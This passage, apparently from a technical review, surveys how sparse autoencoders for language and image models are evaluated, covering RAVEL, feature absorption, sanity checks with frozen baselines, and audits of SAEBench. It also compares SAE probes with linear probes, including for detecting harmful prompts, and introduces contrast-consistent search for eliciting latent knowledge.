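RAVEL tests whether related facts have separate latents. For example, when prompted for the country and language of Paris, a model outputs "France" and "French". The researcher runs both "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the result back into the model. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. If the copied latents represent only the country, the model should now output "Japan" for the country but still output "French" for the language.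 The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The tests cover cities' country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates' field, gender and country of birth. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, while the SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.71 in Chanin's measurement.

RAVEL assumes that these facts are independent inside the model. But if the model derives a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. The test would count this as a failure to isolate the country, so an SAE that had found exactly the model's own feature for "country" would lose points.

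*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues trained one to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely partly on gender. They then found the latents that contributed most to a separate probe for gender, set them to zero, and tested the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

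$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 70%, 80% and 95%, deleting the latents has closed 40% of the gap.

*Targeted probe perturbation* extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researcher trains a probe for each class, deletes the latents most relevant to one class at a time, and measures the damage to every probe. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after she deletes the latents for class $i$. Then

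$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

If deleting a class's latents costs its own probe 30 points on average and the other probes 5, the score is 0.25.

Both tests delete latents instead of amplifying them, because amplifying one or two can change what a model does even when many others represent the same concept. Deletion removes the concept only if the researcher has found nearly all of its latents. But Karvonen and colleagues delete at most 20 latents in their main results, a limit they chose because a person could reasonably inspect that many. An SAE that spreads gender over 50 latents will therefore score badly, even if the model distinguishes 50 things that people would group under gender.

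Which SAE looks best depends heavily on the test. In *Matryoshka* SAEs, small groups of latents sit inside larger ones, and each group has to reconstruct the representation by itself, which forces the smaller groups to learn general concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, these SAEs were slightly worse than some other designs at reconstruction, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on RAVEL, k-sparse probing and both deletion tests. As most other designs grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, their scores for removing spurious correlations got worse, while those of Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

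On a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, a low score can be due to the model rather than the SAE, and comparing SAEs makes sense only when the model represents the concepts being tested.

### Words that start with S

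Karvonen and colleagues suspect that two faults explain why larger SAEs often do worse. One is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace a general one. For example, an SAE might split the category of words that start with S between one latent for capital S and another for lower-case s.

*A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin and colleagues, describes *feature absorption*, which is harder to spot. An SAE may have a latent that seems to detect words starting with S and activates on 95% of them, but doesn't activate on the rest for no obvious reason. The missed words, such as "snake", have their own latents, which also encode the first letter.

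The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose the model has two separate features, with orthogonal unit directions $s$ for "starts with S" and $n$ for "snake", and represents "snake" as $h = s + n$. An SAE with a latent for each feature would activate both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. It could instead use a single latent with direction $(s+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reconstructs $h$ equally well with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "snake", or it would add $s$ a second time. In a TopK SAE, using the single latent frees one of the $k$ places. The incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

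To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe for each first letter and treat its direction, $p$, as the truth about where the model represents that letter. They use k-sparse probing to find the main latent for the letter, adding others if each raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that simple splitting does not count as absorption. Then they look for words where the probe is right but the main latents account for too little of the representation's component along $p$. The score for such a word is the share that comes from other latents:

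$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

where $a_i$ is how active latent $i$ is and $d_i$ is its direction. If the main latent contributes 2 units and the "snake" latent contributes 1, a third of the letter has been absorbed. Words without such a shortfall score zero, and the final score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

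This definition depends on a human category. Missing "snake" is a flaw in the latent only if the latent ought to represent "starts with S", so the fault may lie with either the SAE or the expectation.

The calculation above is the best argument for blaming the SAE, because it shows that training would produce absorption even if the model had exactly the features people expect. The original absorption metric also included a check of whether deleting the absorbing latents changed the model's performance on a spelling task. A change is evidence that the model used information those latents carried. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this check because it doesn't work in later layers, after the model has moved the information elsewhere.

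However, the probe can't establish that the model has a single feature for "starts with S". It is trained on labels that treat all such words alike, and it may succeed even if the model stores the spelling of "snake" as part of its representation of that word. In that case the "snake" latent would accurately describe the model, but the metric would still count it as absorption.

Absorption is a good reason to distrust the gaps in a general latent, because the training objective can create them. But the absorption score doesn't measure how many of the gaps are artificial. The case against the SAE is fairly strong for first letters, since a model that can spell needs that information for every word. It is weaker for a category like "mammal", which the model may have less need to apply uniformly.

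### Hierarchies without a reference list

Absorption is a problem about general and specific concepts, so an SAE's latents could be tested against an existing hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) built each hierarchy from the SAE's own activations instead, and mostly did not test against existing ones. They made one latent the parent of another if it was active at least 90% of the time the other was, with strong activations counting for more. They then measured whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether parents and children were active together in a consistent way.

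The only human hierarchy they used came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and they used it to check two of their measures. ImageNet's child classes scored as more specific than their parents 94% of the time, as they should. This supports the specificity measure, but they did not check the measures of how parents and children activate together against ImageNet.

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on the representations of three image models. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except those from a Matryoshka design trained at several levels of sparsity at once. In one of its hierarchies, "birds" contained chickens, which in turn contained roosters, hens and eggs, but "birds" also contained angels. Another latent grouped swimming pools with billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the shared word "pool", since the image model, CLIP,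 had learned from captions. A design with a built-in hierarchy did badly because the latents meant to be specific often had no clear meaning.

They also distinguish two forms of absorption. In the "hard" form, the general latent is inactive when the specific one is active. In the "soft" form, both are active, but the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens. They found soft absorption in every type of SAE for which they could build a useful hierarchy. Their method is less suited to finding hard absorption, because it doesn't link the "bird" and "chicken" latents if the two are never active together.

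The study needs no labels for the concepts, but it still relies partly on human expectations. It requires "tennis" to be active whenever "tennis racket" is, and that requirement comes from how people organise categories. A model could treat the racket as a cue for tennis without representing it as a member of a tennis category.

### Matching several latents to one label

If an SAE splits a concept across several latents, comparing the label with one latent at a time will underestimate how well the SAE represents the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead match each label with a small group of latents. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and tested them on the 312 bird attributes of the CUB dataset and the 80 types of object labelled in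 COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

They treat each latent as either on or off, and count the group as detecting the concept if at least one of its latents is on (a logical OR). Their algorithm builds the group one latent at a time. It first picks the latent that best matches the label, then sets aside the examples that latent covers and picks the next latent by how well it matches the remaining labelled examples. It stops when another latent no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

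To choose each latent, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5 .$$

Later latents can supply missing examples, but they can't undo a false positive.

Suppose there are twelve photographs of birds, and annotators have labelled the first six "striped breast". An SAE has three relevant latents.

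| Latent | Active on photographs | F1 for the label | $F_{0.5}$ for the label | $F_{0.5}$ for photographs 5 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| C | 5, 6, 9 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Matching by F1 with a single latent would choose B, which covers all the striped birds and two other photographs. The algorithm instead starts with A, which has the highest $F_{0.5}$. That leaves photographs 5 and 6, which C matches best, although C is a poor match for the whole concept on its own. Together, A and C are active on photographs 1 to 6 and on 9, so the group's precision is 6/7, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.92. No labelled photographs remain, so the algorithm stops.

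This rule works well when an SAE has divided the members of a category between latents, but not when a category is the overlap of two latents. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Finding striped bellies requires both latents to be on, but their rule would also accept a striped wing or a plain belly. The rule also can't separate two labelled categories that a single latent merges.

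A larger SAE gives the algorithm more candidates to try. Klotz and colleagues checked how this affects the score by matching the labels with an untrained SAE with random weights. Its score rose steadily with the number of latents, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher than untrained ones. Some other popular measures failed this check, including one that gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

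### Changing one attribute of a picture

Even a latent that matches a concept well above the untrained baseline may be responding to something that often appears with the concept. Four of the images that most strongly activated the best latent for "sports ball" were related to tennis, but one of the four had no ball in it. To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted. In another 2,534, they removed one kind of object from a scene.

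If the matched latents really detect the attribute, they should switch on when the editor adds it and off when the editor removes it. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the detector for the added attribute (+1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, 0 if nothing changes), and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change in the detector for the removed one. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

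Detectors that always responded correctly would score 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing was added. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The best SAE size can differ between this test and the matching test. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the match improved with size for all four designs, but the response eventually declined for three of them. This is probably because a larger SAE has more latents for specific things that tend to occur with an attribute. A latent for one species of sparrow could match "striped breast" well but might not respond when someone adds stripes to a different bird.

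This pattern does not always hold. On birds, the two scores rose and fell together in two of the designs. Matryoshka SAEs responded better to edited scenes as they grew, up to 2,048 latents. The decline was generally milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Some of the decline on birds may also be due to the small dataset, because larger SAEs in two designs were worse at reconstructing new photographs, which suggests overfitting. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of latents, which seems reasonable for these datasets, but it would be a mistake to apply the same numbers to an SAE for a large language model.

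The edited pictures also have flaws. When annotators rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. Detectors for attributes that the edit should have left alone also changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard this as low, but 21% is high if the aim is to show that each detector responds to only one attribute.

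Some apparent failures arise because a label is more specific than the latents that match it. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that activated the latents most strongly lacked the label, but the birds in them were orange underneath. The latents had apparently captured the colour but not its location.

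## Do good scores show that a sparse autoencoder found the model's own features?

Good scores are evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found a model's features only if an SAE that missed them would score badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training SAEs on artificial data with known features, and by comparing SAEs for real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values.

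### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The artificial data were vectors of 100 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features, then made each vector by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the data. They measured reconstruction by the explained variance,

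$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always producing the average vector. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs were Matryoshka, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a batch instead of for each example) and JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own threshold). They explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200.

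In a more realistic version, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The figure of 7% to 9% sounds worse than it is, because it gives a feature that occurs in three of every million examples the same weight as one that occurs in one of every sixteen. If the features an SAE recovered were exactly the most common ones, that 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all feature activations, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. Explained variance depends mainly on the common features, so some gap between the two measures is unsurprising. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence, because rarity can't explain the failure there. With 3,200 directions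 in 100 dimensions, an SAE can evidently approximate most vectors fairly well by combining the wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, and TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

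### Fixing parts of an SAE at random

Nobody can count the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues trained three deliberately weakened versions of each SAE for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using the same data as the original.

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
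- *Frozen encoder*: random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

The best baseline scored nearly as well as the fully trained SAE on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), and slightly better on causal editing, as measured by the RAVEL test (0.73 against 0.72). For the interpretability score, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict whether the latent is active on other texts. If these usual scores measured how well an SAE had learned the model's features, fully trained SAEs should have been far ahead.

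These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline kept up on everything. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
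| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained SAE at editing but was clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents. The SAE with a frozen decoder was nearly as good as the trained one at probing with one latent but much worse at editing. An edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would make none of the intended changes and preserve everything else. The frozen-decoder SAE beat that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

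The editing results from the other layer of Gemma and from Llama are much less informative, because every SAE there scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of the frozen baselines on Llama explained none of the variance, and probes on its latents did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE was barely better than doing nothing, so a baseline could match it without achieving much.

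Korznikov and colleagues also report significance tests, with 30 comparisons for each measure. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. The other comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good, because a test with only three runs of each can easily miss a real difference.

### How random are the baselines?

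An SAE with a frozen decoder still has about 170 million encoder weights to train. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when the latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent contributed some other latent's direction. The five-latent probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, because that test puts the directions back into the model. Freezing the decoder therefore restricts a part of the SAE that the probing and interpretability tests don't use.

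The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about directions too. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it. The limit of 0.8 allows the latent to move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature exactly is less than one in $10^{300}$, but a latent can come to resemble the feature strongly without reaching it.

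They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31. Probing with one latent fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their argument better because the scores changed little under a much tighter constraint, though 0.31 is still about fifteen times the similarity expected by chance.

For probing, the frozen encoder is the most demanding comparison, because training can't change what its latents respond to. Probing with just one of its latents still reached 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches among tens of thousands of latents. Interpretability dropped more, and only about 30% of these latents scored above 0.7.

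Chanin randomised the whole SAE, adjusting only how many latents were active. This random SAE scored 0.744 on five-latent probing, and the trained SAE scored 0.858, so about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing required no learning by the SAE. A probing score is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline, and Klotz and colleagues were right to subtract an untrained SAE's score from their results for images.

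The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version concludes only that the usual scores can't establish whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as "not a verdict against SAEs". The experiments support this narrower claim.

The paper's conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models is still too strong. It is based on the finding that frozen versions of TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on Gemma, but if the scores can't show that an SAE has found the model's features, they can't show that it has missed them either.

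### Responses and related results

A passage in the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is the closest thing to a published reply. It cites a result from the task in which GPT-2 must work out whether Mary or John received the drink. When researchers used small numbers of latents to control the model's answer, SAEs with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Tests based on a known mechanism may therefore be harder to pass with random directions, but such tests exist for very few tasks.

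The frozen decoder has also done badly outside language. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to vectors that summarise places on the Earth's surface. With 16 active latents, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance in one collection of vectors unexplained, compared with 47% for the frozen-decoder baseline.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs trained on the trained model. A random model has learned no features, so an SAE can produce latents that people find easy to describe just by picking up patterns in the text.

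*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a substitute for an SAE without training one. It derived 16,000 "concepts" from the matrix that Gemma 3-4B uses to turn its last representation into predictions of the next word. In probing, these concepts kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. This suggests that training an SAE adds little to this particular score. It does not show that random directions would do as well, because the matrix was trained as part of Gemma.

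### Auditing the tests

Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, examined six of the tests in *SAEBench*. A good test should give the same result when repeated, give an SAE better scores as it trains, and agree with the truth on data where the truth is known.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For the version of k-sparse probing with 113 datasets, the standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score. For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting, which deletes ten latents, it was 39%. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs that a researcher has tested once each must differ by more than

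$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For the original one-latent probing test this comes to 0.035. The trained SAE's lead over its best frozen baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' probing results was 0.029, although they averaged three runs.

Chanin next followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents deleted, scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, as though training made the SAEs worse. For two of the four SAEs, the spurious correlation removal score fell even with the usual ten latents deleted.

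A harder comparison used four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each trained three times. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the settings. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which was a poor guide to features in the artificial data. The other three are the larger probing test with one and with five latents, and one of the RAVEL scores. On several of the remaining tests, including the original one-latent probing, a different setting scored best in each of the three training runs. This is a serious problem for research on SAE designs, which often proceeds by small improvements on these scores.

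To compare the scores with the truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the dataset with correlated features, which Chanin had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 features, about two thirds of them arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and never together with its siblings, much as a dog can be a poodle or a beagle but not both. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity. The main measure of true quality was

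$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\cos(w_j, d_{\pi(j)})\big| ,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $m$ is the number of latents, and $\pi$ pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total as large as possible. Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features.

The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones at removing spurious correlations. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between this score and true quality was 0.65 when the test deleted ten latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the correlation was −0.03. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test. The fact that Matryoshka SAEs get steadily better at removing spurious correlations as they get larger is therefore weaker evidence for that design than it seemed.

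Sparse probing did better, with a correlation with true quality of 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the labels and the number of latents. But the score stops rising long before an SAE is perfect. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also tested labels that combined two or three features, to imitate human categories that a model splits, such as a letter with separate features for its capital and lower-case forms. For labels that matched single features, the correlation with true quality fell from 0.70 with one latent to 0.49 with 16. For combined labels, it rose from 0.48 to 0.87. So the best number of latents to allow depends on how the human category relates to the model's features, which is unknown for a real model.

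Another check used labels for features that none of the SAE's latents represented. On the main dataset, scores for these labels correlated only weakly with an SAE's quality, as one would hope. But the correlation rose to about 0.7 on two variants of the dataset, one where features were active more often and one where their strength varied more. Chanin suggests that a probe can detect a missing feature through latents that tend to be active when that feature is. If so, an SAE can score well on a concept for which it has no latent. The comparison on each variant used only nine SAEs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

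SynthSAEBench suits SAEs because every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume. A test that fails even under these conditions is hard to justify, but a test may pass and still fail on a real model whose features have some other form.

### Are SAEs better than plain probes?

Researchers can avoid the question of true features by testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and compared probes on an SAE's latents with five standard methods applied directly to the representations of Gemma-2-9B. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

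For each task, the researchers selected the best method on held-out examples, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They selected an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on new examples. The researchers expected SAEs to help more when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, but found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

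The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last word. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last word. When those could use the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

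In one task, the SAE seemed to expose errors in the gold labels. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one latent predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did.

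However, that comparison favours any method that often disagrees with the labels. Over all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate when judged by the vote. The ordinary probe could also identify mislabelled sentences.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results in 2025 on a safety task. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on new datasets and on new "jailbreaks", wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They expected SAE probes to generalise better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

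A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new kind. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

However, the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. By looking at the SAE's latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that all the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison.

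After these and other negative results, the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs, but Google DeepMind released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025, which includes Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin found that the most reliable *SAEBench* test was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

An SAE could find the model's features and still lose to a linear probe. The probe learns from labels for the exact question being tested, and it can combine any number of features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over a linear probe. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that a perfect SAE would have beaten the probe. Their results are good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful prompts, but weaker evidence about what the model represents.

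### Three readings of a low score

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the poor match between their SAEs' latents and "harmful intent". When an SAE has no good latent for a human category, there are at least three possible reasons. The SAE may have missed or distorted a feature that the model has, the model may lack the concept, or the model may use different categories that split the human one, merge it with others or partly overlap it.

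The linear probe's success shows that information about harmful intent is present, but not that the model has a single feature for it, because the probe may be adding up many signals, such as violence, danger and profanity. But at least part of the problem lies with the SAE, which discarded some relevant information. On the new prompts, a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original representations. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes.

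An SAE's failure can look like either of the other possibilities. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, Harvard's Kempner Institute, 2025) shows that each type of SAE can detect only concepts with a certain geometry. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

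Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with cold places at −1, mild ones at 0 and hot ones at 1, in equal numbers. One ReLU latent can detect exactly the hot places and another exactly the cold ones. But no latent can detect only the mild places, because each latent is active on everything to one side of a threshold. The best latent for mild places is active on the mild and hot places together, with precision 0.5, recall 1 and F1 0.67.

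A researcher who saw that score might conclude that the model has no concept of mild weather. If she looked at what activates the latent, she might instead conclude that the model merges mild and hot into one category, "not cold". Both conclusions would be wrong if later layers treated mild places as a separate group. An ordinary linear probe for "mild" would fail for the same reason as the SAE, so its failure would seem to confirm the mistake.

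TopK SAEs are built on a different assumption, that each concept has its own range of angles, because only the latents with the largest values stay active. Two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin are therefore hard to separate. The fixed number of active latents is also a problem, because a yes-or-no fact may need only one while a concept that varies in many ways may need dozens. Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed artificial concepts badly when the concepts had more dimensions than the SAE had active latents.

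They designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent has a position $w_i$ and responds to how close a representation is to it:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert h - w_i \rVert_2^2 .$$

Sparsemax turns the distances into activations that add up to 1. Most of them are zero, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. On artificial clusters of points, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had high F1 scores for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but low scores for one that a line couldn't separate. SpaDE had high scores for both. It also produced more specific latents on an image model and on a small language model trained on formal languages.

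If a category's score rises sharply when a researcher changes the type of SAE, the low score was probably due to the first SAE, which may have missed a cluster because it was designed to find flat boundaries. But the higher score doesn't show that the model uses the category. In the temperature example, SpaDE could produce a latent for "mild" even if the model only ever used temperature as a continuous quantity, because an SAE designed to find clusters can split a continuous scale into pieces.

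Other evidence also suggests that an SAE's failures often come from the SAE itself. An SAE recovered nearly all or nearly none of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common features, depending only on its design. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower method of finding features from the directions of a trained TopK SAE. Their match with the true features was initially 0.87, compared with 0.30 for random directions. Five rounds of the slower method raised it to 0.94, which took about 50 rounds from a random start. So the SAE had learned much of the structure, and better optimisation could recover more of it.

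It is harder to tell an SAE's failure from a real difference in how the model divides up concepts. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent was not active on the French phrase. The model may have separate features for the two phrases, in which case the latent is accurate and the label is too broad. Or it may have one feature for living rooms in any language, which the SAE has split. Finding another latent for the French phrase would fit both explanations. A better test would be to change the model's internal state along the English latent's direction and see whether the model's handling of the French phrase changes too.

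## How can a method be graded on what a model knows or believes?

A method meant to read what a model believes should be graded against the model's beliefs, but nobody has labels for those. People can label whether a statement such as "cats are mammals" is true. A perfect method should disagree with such labels when the model is mistaken, and also when people are mistaken and the model knows the right answer. The second case is what makes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) worth attempting.

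If a model's beliefs match the gold labels on 80% of questions, a method that read those beliefs perfectly would score 80%. A probe trained on the labels might score higher by combining clues that the model never puts together, even though it would read the model's beliefs less accurately than the perfect method.

### Using logic in place of labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method meant to find a model's beliefs without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researcher records the model's representation of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" representation from each "Yes" representation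 and the average "No" representation from each "No" representation, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

A linear probe gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises, on average over the pairs,

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term favors confident outputs by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final score is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, here 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

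The loss does not show which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the one that agreed better with the gold labels, so accuracy can't fall below 50%.

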